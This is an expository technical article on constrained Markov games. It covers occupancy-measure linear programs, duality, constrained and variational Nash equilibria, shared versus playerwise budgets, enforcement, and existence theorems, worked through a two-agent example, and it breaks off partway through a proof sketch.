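# Constrained Markov games: finding and checking equilibria among agents with safety constraints

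## From one constrained agent to several

A constrained Markov game models several agents acting in a shared, changing environment. Each agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, while certain total costs must stay within a budget. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of road traffic, where every car should reach its destination quickly without colliding with others. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) adds the example of wireless networks, where users compete for service under limits on latency and average power.

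The subject draws on reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn to act from rewards), game theory and constrained optimization. Its central object is an equilibrium, a set of behaviours that respects the budgets and in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour while still respecting them. The theory for a single agent is old and well developed. Much of it no longer holds when there is a second agent, and a game with two agents and two actions each is enough to show why.

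### One agent with a budget

Constrained Markov games build on a single-agent model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states s and a finite set of actions a. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a function r(s, a) gives the immediate reward, and a distribution ρ gives the initial state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent picks action a in state s.

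The discounted value of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

If each reward lies between 0 and 1, this total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call the "effective horizon" in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. The finite-horizon version adds up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number H of steps and lets the policy depend on the step number. Jordan and colleagues use a third convention, in which the process stops at random with at least some fixed probability at each step. This has much the same effect as discounting.

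A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget b. Write C(π) for the expected discounted cost, defined just like R(π). The problem is then to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b,

with one such inequality for each cost if there are several. Some authors flip the sign and require a second kind of reward to stay above a threshold, which changes nothing of substance. The budget limits an average, over the luck of individual runs and over initial states. A single run may overspend, and a policy that keeps to the budget from one initial distribution may break it from another.

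An MDP without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in a CMDP the optimal policy is in general stochastic. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this difference as a central difficulty for algorithm design. For example, consider a problem with one state and one step, where a safe action has reward 2 and cost 0, a risky action has reward 4 and cost 1, and the budget for expected cost is 1/2. Always choosing the safe action gives a reward of 2, and always choosing the risky one exceeds the budget. The optimal policy chooses each with probability 1/2, which gives an expected reward of 3 and an expected cost of exactly 1/2. A theorem in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) shows that a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every step) with at most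 M more actions than a deterministic policy. In this example M is 1, and the optimal policy uses two actions instead of one.

### The linear program underneath

Seen as a problem about policies, a CMDP looks unpleasant. Changing the behaviour in one state changes how often the agent reaches the others, so probabilities chosen in different states multiply one another, and R and C are in general not convex in π. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Optimization over convex sets is usually manageable, and outside them there are few guarantees.)

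A change of variables removes the trouble. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Chen and colleagues multiply this by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to one; the choice is cosmetic. Reward and cost are now weighted sums of d, and the CMDP becomes:

- maximise Σₛₐ d(s, a) r(s, a)
- subject to Σₛₐ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b,
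- Σₐ d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σₛ′ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′) for every state s,
- and d(s, a) ≥ 0 throughout.

The third line is a conservation law: visits to s equal initial visits plus discounted arrivals. Everything here is linear in d. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that policy optimization is non-convex in the policy's parameters but a linear program in occupancy space, and that a budget adds one more linear inequality.

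A solution d gives the policy π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′). Where the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches the state, so *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) leaves the choice there arbitrary. When γ < 1, the conservation equations have exactly one solution for a fixed policy, so the recovered policy has occupancy measure d. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) contains a proof along these lines. The argument also shows that the agent gains nothing from memory, because a policy that uses the entire past has some occupancy measure, and a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure earns the same reward at the same cost.

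Linear programs come with a theory of prices. Let a multiplier λ ≥ 0 be the price of one unit of cost, and define

L(π, λ) = R(π) + λ (b − C(π)).

For a fixed multiplier λ ≥ 0, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, plus a constant. Let D(λ) be the best value it can reach. D(λ) is never below the constrained optimum, because the λ terms never lower the value of a policy that stays within budget. The dual problem is to minimize D(λ) over λ, and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the constrained optimum. In the small example, D(λ) is the larger of 2 + λ/2 (play safe) and 4 − λ/2 (take the risk). The two lines cross at λ = 2, where D reaches its minimum of 3. The constrained optimum is also 3, so the gap is zero.

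This holds for CMDPs generally. In the 1990s, Altman showed in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the primal and dual linear programs have no gap under appropriate conditions. The result most cited in reinforcement learning comes from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019), which allows continuous states and actions. It assumes bounded rewards and Slater's condition, meaning that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. The proof considers how the best achievable reward changes as the constraints tighten. Suppose we have an optimal policy for each of two levels of tightening. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy has the weighted average of the two policies' occupancy measures. That policy earns the weighted average of the rewards and meets the weighted average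 of the constraints. This averaging step, on which the whole proof depends, shows that the best reward is a concave function of the tightening. By a standard theorem of convex analysis, concavity and Slater's condition together imply a zero gap.

The slack in Slater's condition also gives an upper bound on the optimal multiplier. The linear-programming proof in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* shows that the multiplier is at most the difference between the optimal reward and the reward of a policy with slack, divided by that policy's slack. In the small example, playing safe earns 1 less than the optimum and has a slack of 1/2, so the bound is 2, which equals the optimal multiplier.

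A zero duality gap means that the right multiplier λ gives the right value, but not necessarily the right policy. At λ = 2 the safe and risky actions tie, so always taking the risk, which exceeds the budget, looks as good as the correct half-and-half mixture. For this reason, primal-dual methods, which alternate between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, can oscillate. Lu and colleagues show this oscillation on a two-action problem and point out that the usual guarantees cover only a policy drawn at random from all those tried along the way. They prove a guarantee for the final policy, using roughly 1/ε^3.5 policy-gradient evaluations for an error of ε. The zero-gap result also assumes a single fixed transition rule. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a gap appears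 once a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range.

### Several agents

In a Markov game, m agents act at once. Agent i picks aᵢ from its own set of actions, and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₘ) determines both the probabilities of the next state and each agent's reward rᵢ(s, a). Agents who randomise independently follow what Chen and colleagues term a product policy, because the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities:

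π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × … × πₘ(aₘ | s).

Let π₋ᵢ be the policies of every agent except i, and let Rᵢ(π) be agent i's value. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy π in which no agent i can raise Rᵢ by changing πᵢ alone.

A constrained Markov game adds costs that depend on the joint action too. Let Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ be the constraint on agent i; in the games of Alatur and colleagues and of Jordan and colleagues, every agent faces the same costs and budgets. What agent i may do now depends on what the others are doing. Its feasible response set is

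Fᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = { πᵢ : Cᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ bᵢ }.

A constrained Nash equilibrium is a product policy π* that satisfies every constraint and for which

Rᵢ(π*) ≥ Rᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every πᵢ in Fᵢ(π*₋ᵢ).

If the inequality may fail by up to ε, the profile is an ε-equilibrium. Optimization researchers call this kind of equilibrium a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's allowed choices depend on the other agents' choices. It exists only if the game meets certain conditions. The definition covers only deviations that satisfy the deviating agent's constraint, so an agent at an equilibrium might still be able to gain a lot by violating its constraint.

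The single-agent theory applies only when the policies of all agents but one are fixed. The fixed agents' random actions then become part of the environment, so the remaining agent faces a CMDP. It can find a best response by solving a linear program, and it need only consider stationary policies. If the model is known, we can check whether a candidate profile is an equilibrium by solving m linear programs, one per agent. Finding an equilibrium is harder because the coefficients of each agent's program depend on the solutions to the others' programs.

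### A two-agent game with all its equilibria

Alatur and colleagues built a small game that can be solved by hand. It has one state, and two agents each choose action 1 or action 2. Both receive the same reward, which is 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2, and 2 if they differ. The cost is 1 when both choose action 2, the combination with the highest reward, and 0 otherwise. The shared budget is 1/2.

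Let x and y be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 choose action 2. Multiplying out gives an expected reward of

3(1 − x)(1 − y) + 2x(1 − y) + 2(1 − x)y + 4xy = 3 − x − y + 3xy,

and an expected cost of xy. Agent 1's feasible response set is every x up to 1 when y ≤ 1/2, and every x up to 1/(2y) when y is larger. At y = 1 its reward is 2 + 2x and its cost is x, which is the small single-agent example from before.

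For a fixed y, the reward changes with x at the rate 3y − 1. If y is below 1/3, agent 1's best reply is x = 0. Agent 2's best reply to x = 0 is y = 0, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium. If y equals 1/3, agent 1 is indifferent, but y = 1/3 is a best reply for agent 2 only if x is also 1/3, so (1/3, 1/3) is an equilibrium.

If y is above 1/3, agent 1 makes x as large as the constraint allows. When y is between 1/3 and 1/2, agent 1 chooses x = 1 and agent 2 responds with y = 1/2, so no equilibrium has y strictly between 1/3 and 1/2. When y is at least 1/2, agent 1 chooses x = 1/(2y), which uses the whole budget and puts agent 2 at its own limit as well. Every point with xy = 1/2 and both probabilities between 1/2 and 1 is therefore an equilibrium. The reward along this curve is 4.5 − (x + y).

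| Profile (x, y) | Reward | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | equilibrium |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 2.67 | 0.11 | equilibrium |
| (1, 1/2) or (1/2, 1) | 3 | 0.5 | equilibria, ends of the curve |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 3.09 | 0.5 | equilibrium, middle of the curve |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | breaks the budget |

The best of these rewards is 4.5 − √2 ≈ 3.09, at x = y = √½. (Alatur and colleagues mistakenly give this optimum as 3 at one point in their proof.) Without the budget, the game would have three equilibria, (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3) and (1, 1). The constraint replaces (1, 1) with a curve of equilibria on which both agents would like to choose action 2 more often, but neither can. At (1, 1/2), both would earn more if agent 1 used less of the budget and agent 2 used more, but both agents would have to change at once, and the equilibrium condition tests only one agent's change at a time.

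### Why the linear program breaks

The set of joint occupancy measures that independent agents can reach is not convex, because the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual probabilities. With one state and one step, the joint occupancy measure is the distribution over the four joint actions. Independent agents can put all the probability on "both choose 1", or all of it on "both choose 2". They cannot put half on each, because their choices would have to match every time even though each agent randomizes separately. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) illustrates the same failure in a game with two states, for players who use identical policies. Describing each agent separately does not remove the problem. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) works with marginal occupancy measures, which record the visits to each state together with one agent's own action. One agent's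 marginal problem is well behaved when the other agents' policies are fixed, but when all the policies vary, the product reappears, here as the term 3xy in the reward and as xy in the cost. Even the feasible region is not convex, since (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1) both meet the budget exactly, while their midpoint (3/4, 3/4) has a cost of 9/16, which exceeds it.

So the averaging step in the proof of Paternain and colleagues fails here. A single controller choosing for both agents could toss one coin, play "both choose 1" on heads and "both choose 2" on tails, and earn 3.5 at a cost of exactly 1/2. This solves the CMDP over joint actions, but as Alatur and colleagues remark, such a solution need not factor into independent policies. Independent agents earn at most 3.09, and the difference of 0.41 is also this game's duality gap.

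## Writing down the constraints: whose cost and whose duty

In the two-agent game of Alatur and colleagues, both agents have to keep the expected cost xy within 1/2. If the budget applies only to agent 1, perhaps because agent 1 alone bears the cost, most of the equilibria disappear, even though the rewards, the cost and the limit of 1/2 stay the same. At (0.71, 0.71), agent 2 can now raise the reward from 3.09 to 3.41 by switching to y = 1. This raises the cost to 0.71 and breaks agent 1's budget, but the definition of a constrained Nash equilibrium allows the deviation because agent 2 has no budget of its own. Agent 1 then has to cut x to 1/2. Of the curve of equilibria with xy = 1/2, only the end point (1/2, 1) survives, with a reward of 3. The equilibria (0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3) also survive, because the cost there is below 1/2.

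### Playerwise and shared constraints

A playerwise constraint, Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ, binds only agent i, though the cost Cᵢ may depend on what the others do. A shared constraint, C(π) ≤ b, binds every agent. Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues study a playerwise case in *Constrained stochastic games in wireless networks* (2007). Several radio nodes send data to one access point, and each node chooses its transmission power and how much traffic to admit. Each maximises its own expected throughput within its own power and delay limits, and that throughput depends on what all the nodes do.

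With playerwise constraints, a deviation only has to satisfy the deviating agent's own budget, as in the two-player definition in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021). With a shared constraint, there is only one budget, so any allowed deviation from a feasible profile leads to another feasible profile.

Playerwise constraints can leave an agent with no feasible policy. Braouezec and Kiani (2021), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, give an extreme example. Each agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and wants it to be small. If all the others pick at least 0.9, an agent may pick any number from 0.5 up. If any of the others picks less than 0.9, the agent has no permitted choice. They compare this to a fiscal union whose members have promised to keep tax rates above a threshold. When everyone is at 0.9, each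 agent would rather cut to 0.5. Its own constraint permits this, but the others are then left with no permitted choice. The game has no equilibrium. If every agent must instead respect everyone's constraints, nobody may go below 0.9, and the only equilibrium is for all agents to pick 0.9.

Braouezec and Kiani prove a general result that explains this. Let K be the set of profiles that satisfy all the playerwise constraints, and require every agent to keep the joint profile inside K. Every equilibrium of the playerwise game is still an equilibrium, and new ones may appear. This is because sharing the constraints only removes deviations, so a profile with no profitable deviation before still has none. In the two-agent game, making agent 2 also responsible for agent 1's budget expands the single equilibrium (1/2, 1) back into a curve of equilibria.

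Another of their examples shows who gains from the change. Two agents each want their own number to be small. Agent 1 must keep the sum at or below 1, and agent 2 must keep it at or above 1/2. With playerwise constraints, agent 1 picks 0 and agent 2 has to supply the whole 1/2. With shared constraints, (1/2, 0) is also an equilibrium. Braouezec and Kiani mention only these two points, but every split of 1/2 between the agents is an equilibrium under shared constraints.

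Sharing constraints in this sense differs from pooling budgets. Suppose two countries have emission caps of 3 and 2, and both promise to respect both caps. They still can't emit 2 and 3 respectively, because the second country would exceed its cap, whereas a single joint cap of 5 would allow it.

A shared constraint doesn't guarantee a feasible response everywhere either. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives an example in which two agents choose numbers between 0 and 1, and the product (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) has to lie between 1/111 and 1/11. If agent 1 chooses 1/2, the product is zero whatever agent 2 chooses, so agent 2 has no feasible response. Under a shared constraint, though, agent 1 can't reach 1/2 by an allowed deviation from a feasible profile, but it can if both agents move at once.

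### How much an agent cares about the others' budgets

*Constrained Games* (2009) points out that each player's payoffs and constraints don't fully define a game. The model must also specify how each player values the others meeting their constraints. In *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player* (2007), Altman, Sarkar and Solan distinguish three attitudes. An indifferent player doesn't care whether the other meets its constraint. An aggressive player mainly aims to make the other violate its constraint. In the joint case, both players share the constraint.

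In the two-agent game, if agent 2 is indifferent, the equilibria are the three points found above for a budget on agent 1 alone. If the budget is joint, the curve of equilibria reappears. If agent 2 is aggressive, agent 1 can use only policies that keep xy ≤ 1/2 for every possible y, so it is restricted to x ≤ 1/2. If an aggressive agent 2 otherwise maximises its reward, the equilibria are the same three points as under indifference, but agent 1 can no longer choose a larger x when y is small. The usual definition of a constrained Nash equilibrium with playerwise constraints assumes indifference. This is a strong assumption for competing firms, for example, which may be glad to see a rival reach its regulatory limit. Altman, Sarkar and Solan nevertheless adopt it for zero-sum games (one player's gain is the other's loss), because an equilibrium may not exist under the other two attitudes.

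### Whose actions drive the cost

Altman, Sarkar and Solan call a player's constraints orthogonal if they depend only on that player's own strategy. If all constraints are orthogonal, no agent can use up or exceed another's constraint budget, so each agent has a fixed set of permitted policies and the game is an ordinary Nash game with smaller policy sets.

In a Markov game, orthogonality requires more than a cost function that ignores the others' actions. If the others influence the state, they affect how often agent i visits states where its actions incur high costs, so its long-run cost still depends on their policies. Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, study two kinds of game where this dependence need not arise. In the first, a single player controls the transitions, and in the second, each player has a separate state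 that only that player's actions affect.

The player without control over the transitions needs a different type of budget if its constraint is to be orthogonal. Altman, Sarkar and Solan introduced one, the subscription constraint, and Singh and Hemachandra take it over. An ordinary cost, which they call realization-based, weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs. A subscription cost adds up the planned probabilities without that weighting:

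- realization-based: Σₛₐ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b,
- subscription-based: Σₛₐ π(a | s) c(s, a) ≤ b.

Suppose a node is busy one step in ten and uses a premium link, at a cost of 1, only when busy. Its realization-based cost is 0.1 per step, but its subscription cost is 1 because the plan reserves the link fully in one state. A budget of 1/2 therefore permits this policy under the realization-based rule but not under the subscription rule. The motivation for the subscription rule is billing, since a customer can pay for planned use in advance and the provider doesn't have to measure actual use. The rule is a poor fit for safety because a dangerous action counts as much in a state the agent almost never visits as in one it visits constantly.

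Whether a constraint is based on subscription or realization is therefore a separate choice from whether it depends on a player's own actions or on others' actions. In the single-controller game of Singh and Hemachandra, player 1 has subscription constraints, which are always orthogonal, and player 2 has realization-based constraints that may depend on both players. Dependence on player 1's actions makes the mathematics harder. In the zero-sum version, Altman, Sarkar and Solan obtain a linear program when player 2's constrained cost does not depend on player 1's actions. When it does, the program contains products of player 1's policy and player 2's multiplier, so it is no longer linear.

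### Which total the budget limits

For games that never end, Singh and Hemachandra use either the discounted cost, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on a per-step scale, or the average cost. If cₜ is the cost at step t, the average cost is the limit of (1/T)(E[c₀] + … + E[c_{T−1}]) as T grows (the upper limit, if the averages don't settle). The two can disagree completely. If a process has a cost of 1 in each of its first 1,000 steps and 0 afterwards, its average cost is 0, but its discounted cost with γ = 0.99 is above 0.9999. If the cost is instead 0 for the first 1,000 steps and 1 in every step after that, the average cost is 1 and the discounted cost is below 0.0001. Agents can therefore meet a discounted budget by delaying harm, and they can meet an average budget despite any amount of harm during a finite start-up period. A finite-horizon budget counts H steps equally and doesn't account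 for the state the agents leave behind. An undiscounted total over unlimited time is finite only if the costs eventually stop, for example because the process ends.

The average criterion also requires irreducibility, meaning that every state stays reachable from every other. Without it, a tiny change in a policy can cut off part of the state space and make the long-run cost jump. The existence result that Singh and Hemachandra rely on requires irreducibility for average costs but not for discounted ones.

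All of these budgets limit expected cost. At the equilibrium (0.71, 0.71) of the two-agent game, half of all plays cost 1, twice the budget of 1/2, and the other half cost nothing. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that a run costs at least k times the budget with probability at most 1/k, and this equilibrium reaches that limit for k = 2. The expectation also averages over the other agents' random choices, so an agent may exceed its budget on a given run because of another agent's choice.

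A constraint on expected average cost can give a stronger guarantee about individual runs. If the process is irreducible and the policies are stationary, the average cost of almost every run approaches the expected one. But a policy with memory could toss a coin at the start, then incur a cost of 1 at every step on heads and 0 on tails. Its expected average cost is 1/2, but half of its runs have an average cost of 1. Where a single collision is unacceptable, the budget has to hold on every run, which is a different kind of constraint from a limit on expected cost.

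### Why a shared budget has many equilibria

Some papers treat a shared constraint as assigning responsibility. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2024), for instance, assumes that all players share a constraint so that everyone is equally responsible for satisfying it. But equal responsibility doesn't determine who gives way, as a small one-shot example shows.

Two agents use amounts x₁ and x₂ of a resource, with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Agent 1's utility is 2 log x₁ and agent 2's is log x₂. Both always want more, so each agent's best response is to take whatever the other leaves. Every split (t, 1 − t) with 0 < t < 1 is therefore an equilibrium, whether agent 1 gets 99 percent of the resource or 1 percent, because neither agent can take more without breaking the constraint and neither wants less.

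There can be many equilibria even when each agent wants only a limited amount. In an example from *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007), agent 1 wants x₁ = 1, agent 2 wants x₂ = 1/2, each minimizes its squared distance from its target, and the sum may again be at most 1. The targets add up to 1/2 more than the limit, and any way of dividing this shortfall between the agents is an equilibrium, from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0).

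The freedom arises because each agent solves its own constrained problem at an equilibrium, so each has its own multiplier for the constraint. In the logarithmic example, agent 1's multiplier is its marginal utility 2/x₁, and agent 2's is 1/x₂. The equilibrium conditions require only that both be nonnegative. This leaves one budget equation for two amounts, and therefore one degree of freedom.

| Split (x₁, x₂) | Agent 1's multiplier | Agent 2's multiplier |
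|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 2 |
| (0.67, 0.33) | 3 | 3 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 2.2 | 10 |

### Equal multipliers as a selection rule

According to Facchinei and Kanzow, the economist Gérard Debreu in 1952 introduced games whose constraints depend on the other players' choices. J. B. Rosen later observed that shared constraints usually give such games several equilibria. In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965), he proved that such games have equilibria under suitable assumptions, and he called a subclass of these equilibria normalized. In a normalized equilibrium, the agents' multipliers for a shared constraint are in fixed proportions, r₁λ₁ = r₂λ₂ = …, for chosen positive weights r. If the weights are all equal, so are the multipliers. This case is also called a variational equilibrium, and many authors use "normalized" to mean only this case.

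For the logarithmic utilities, equal multipliers require 2/x₁ = 1/x₂. Together with x₁ + x₂ = 1, this gives x₁ = 2/3, x₂ = 1/3 and a multiplier of 3. In Facchinei and Kanzow's example, the same rule gives (3/4, 1/4), which puts each agent 1/4 below its preferred value.

The word "variational" comes from an equivalent condition. With uᵢ for agent i's utility, a feasible x* is a variational equilibrium if

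Σᵢ ∇ᵢuᵢ(x*) · (xᵢ − xᵢ*) ≤ 0 for every feasible joint profile x.

In an ordinary equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. This condition also covers joint changes, such as moving a little of the resource from agent 2 to agent 1, and requires that the agents' marginal gains and losses never add up to a net gain. At (1/2, 1/2), that transfer would give agent 1 a marginal gain of 4 and agent 2 a marginal loss of 2, so the condition fails.

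The rule has several advantages. According to *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020), a normalized equilibrium exists for any positive weights as long as the game is feasible, and it is unique if the game is strictly monotone (roughly, if each agent's own diminishing returns outweigh the effects the agents have on one another). Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad (2026), in *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, call variational equilibria economically meaningful because every agent faces the same price for the same scarce resource. The rule also simplifies computation, since an algorithm can solve one variational inequality over a fixed set instead of tracking sets that change with every agent's choice. Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026) show in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* that if each agent's utility depends only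 on its own amount, the rule selects the equilibrium with the highest total utility. For example, the split (2/3, 1/3) maximises 2 log x₁ + log x₂.

Relying on the total is also the weak point, because adding utilities assumes that they share a scale. Doubling agent 2's utility leaves its preferences unchanged, and every split is still an equilibrium, but equal multipliers now select (1/2, 1/2). Hall and colleagues prove that rescaling individual utilities never changes the set of all equilibria but generally changes the variational equilibrium. In their example of two identical electric cars sharing a charging capacity of 1, the rule gives each car half. Tripling the first car's cost function changes the split to 0.659 and 0.341. This may be what the operator wants if the factor of 3 reflects a real, measured need, but if the owner reported it, the rule rewards exaggeration. Hall and colleagues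 instead propose stating a fairness criterion first and then picking the equilibrium that does best on it. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' improvements over a benchmark and isn't affected by individual rescaling.

Choosing the weights still means choosing which agent gives way. In the logarithmic example, weights r₁ and r₂ give agent 1 the share 2r₁/(2r₁ + r₂), which can be anything between 0 and 1. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Bears the Burden?* that, for convex games under regularity conditions, shifting the weights moves the equilibrium smoothly while every binding cost stays at its budget, though total welfare may change. They use this result to learn the weights during training.

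Researchers often don't make this choice deliberately. *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes equal multipliers as the de facto standard, so common that many works don't mention assuming them. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) traces this to a standard reformulation that is biased toward equal multipliers. Requiring equal multipliers can also fail to single out one equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Data Markets* (2020) describes a market game with a family of equilibria in which, if one is variational, all of them are.

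The two-agent game with its shared budget falls in between. On the curve xy = 1/2, between its endpoints, agent 1's multiplier is 3 − 1/y and agent 2's is 3 − 1/x. They are equal there only at x = y = √½, the best equilibrium, where both are about 1.59. The multipliers are also equal at (0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3), where the budget has slack and both are zero. The rule therefore reduces infinitely many equilibria to three but doesn't distinguish the best of them from the worst. The uniqueness theorems don't apply here because the game isn't monotone and its feasible region isn't convex.

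### Why would the agents obey?

An agent at a constrained Nash equilibrium may still gain by breaking its own constraint. At (0.71, 0.71), either agent could raise the reward to 3.41 by playing action 2 with certainty, so we need a reason why it doesn't. Facchinei and Kanzow also quote a logical difficulty from a 1983 book by the economist Ichiishi. Each agent has to know the others' strategies to know what it may do, so if all the agents choose at the same time, nothing ensures that their choices satisfy the constraints together. Ichiishi concluded that the model is only a "pseudo-game", useful for proving existence theorems.

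One reply is that the players often don't choose their own strategies. Facchinei and Kanzow describe internet lines bundled in one cable, where the signal on each line interferes with the others. Engineers treat each line as a player that minimises its power while maintaining a required transmission rate. A single operator then computes the equilibrium and sets the power levels. The same reply works for a team of robots with one owner, though the owner could also consider joint policies that aren't equilibria.

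When the agents are independent, something has to hold them to the constraint. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) lists agreements, self-restriction and outside enforcement such as regulation as the typical answers. Braouezec and Kiani distinguish an external enforcer who can fine offenders from a group that has to rely on its members' mutual restraint, as in most international treaties. The second arrangement is much weaker because it depends on goodwill when members would gain by breaking the agreement.

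Physical limits are a stronger answer where they exist. *Games with forbidden situations. Models with hard constraints* (2010) treats conflicts in which violating a constraint is physically impossible. A companion paper, *Games with forbidden situations. Models with soft constraints* (2010), treats those in which a violation is possible but undesirable for some players. Many limits that look hard are soft, however. Tatarenko and colleagues mention the ratings of power lines and transformers, but a line can carry more than its rating until it overheats or a breaker trips. Even when a supply is fixed, two agents can each ask for 60% of it, so a complete model needs a rule for what each gets, and that rule changes the game.

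*Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* moves coupled constraints into the payoffs as penalties, to turn the game into an ordinary one without such constraints. In the logarithmic example, suppose each agent pays a fine of κ for every unit by which total use exceeds 1. Agent 1 then refrains from overuse if its marginal utility 2/x₁ is at most κ, and agent 2 if 1/x₂ is at most κ. With κ = 10, every split that gives agent 1 between 0.2 and 0.9 is an equilibrium. With κ = 3, only (2/3, 1/3) remains. With κ below 3, the agents overuse the resource and pay the fine. An agent's multiplier is thus the smallest fine per unit that stops it from overusing the resource, and in this example the equal-multiplier split is the one that the lowest uniform fine can sustain. This argument for Rosen's rule doesn't depend on fairness, but it assumes that agents value the fine in the same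 units as their utilities.

Expected budgets make enforcement harder still in constrained Markov games. A breaker responds to the load at a given moment, but no device can cap an average over runs that mostly never happen. An inspector who watches one play of the two-agent game sees a cost of 0 or 1, and neither outcome proves that anyone's policy was too risky. Charging for each unit of cost as it occurs avoids this problem, because the expected charge is the price times the expected cost. But at the price of 1.59, an agent whose partner plays 0.71 earns the same from every x, so the charge removes the agent's incentive to exceed the budget but gives it no reason to choose 0.71.

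## Checking that an equilibrium exists

A constrained game can be well defined and still have no equilibrium, as Braouezec and Kiani's example with a threshold of 0.9 showed. Existence theorems rule out such games through assumptions, most of which concern how much room each agent has to meet its constraint when the others don't help.

### The theorem for finite games

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021), in *Constrained discounted stochastic games*, credit Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz with the first study of constrained Markov games with finitely many states and actions. Altman and Shwartz's theorem, published in 2000, guarantees a constrained Nash equilibrium in stationary policies under the strong Slater condition:

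for every agent i and all stationary policies π₋ᵢ of the others, some policy πᵢ gives Cᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) < bᵢ.

An agent with several costs must have a single policy that keeps all of them below budget. Some agents may use a discounted criterion and others an average one. The theorem assumes nothing more for discounted costs, but for average costs it adds an ergodicity condition, which roughly means that under every stationary profile there is a single set of states to which the process keeps returning.

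The condition prevents the jumps in long-run cost mentioned earlier. Suppose an agent leaves a free state with probability δ at each step and then stays forever in a state that costs 1 per step. If δ = 0, the average cost is 0. If δ = 0.0001, the average cost is 1, because the agent eventually leaves the free state. The discounted cost with γ = 0.99, scaled to a per-step figure, rises only from 0 to about 0.01.

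Games with a finite horizon H need no separate theorem because we can turn them into discounted games with finitely many states. To do this, we include the step number in the state, divide the rewards and costs at step t by γᵗ to cancel the discounting, and send the process to a state without rewards or costs after the last step.

For a single agent, Slater's condition requires a policy that satisfies the constraints with slack. The strong version requires every agent to have such a policy whatever the other agents do. Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025), in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*, say that this is often unrealistic. In traffic, for instance, each vehicle would have to be able to avoid collisions however the others behave.

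With two agents and one discounted cost each, we can check the condition for agent 1 by ignoring all rewards and considering the zero-sum Markov game in which agent 1 minimizes its cost and agent 2 maximizes it. Agent 1 meets the condition exactly when the value of this game is below b₁. By the minimax theorem for such games, agent 1 then has one fixed policy that keeps its cost below b₁ against every policy of agent 2. With more agents or more costs, the minimax argument no longer applies in this form, and the slack policy may have to change with the others' behaviour.

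The two-agent game of Alatur and colleagues meets the theorem's condition. Agent 1 can make the cost xy zero for every y by choosing x = 0, and agent 2 can do the same for every x by choosing y = 0. To apply the theorem, we treat the shared budget as two identical playerwise budgets. The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but this game has infinitely many.

### How the proof works

With the other agents' policies fixed, agent i can find its best responses by solving a linear program over its occupancy measure dᵢ(s, aᵢ), as in the first section. Slater's condition ensures that the program has a feasible point. The set of optimal solutions is convex because the program is linear, and it is also compact (closed and bounded).

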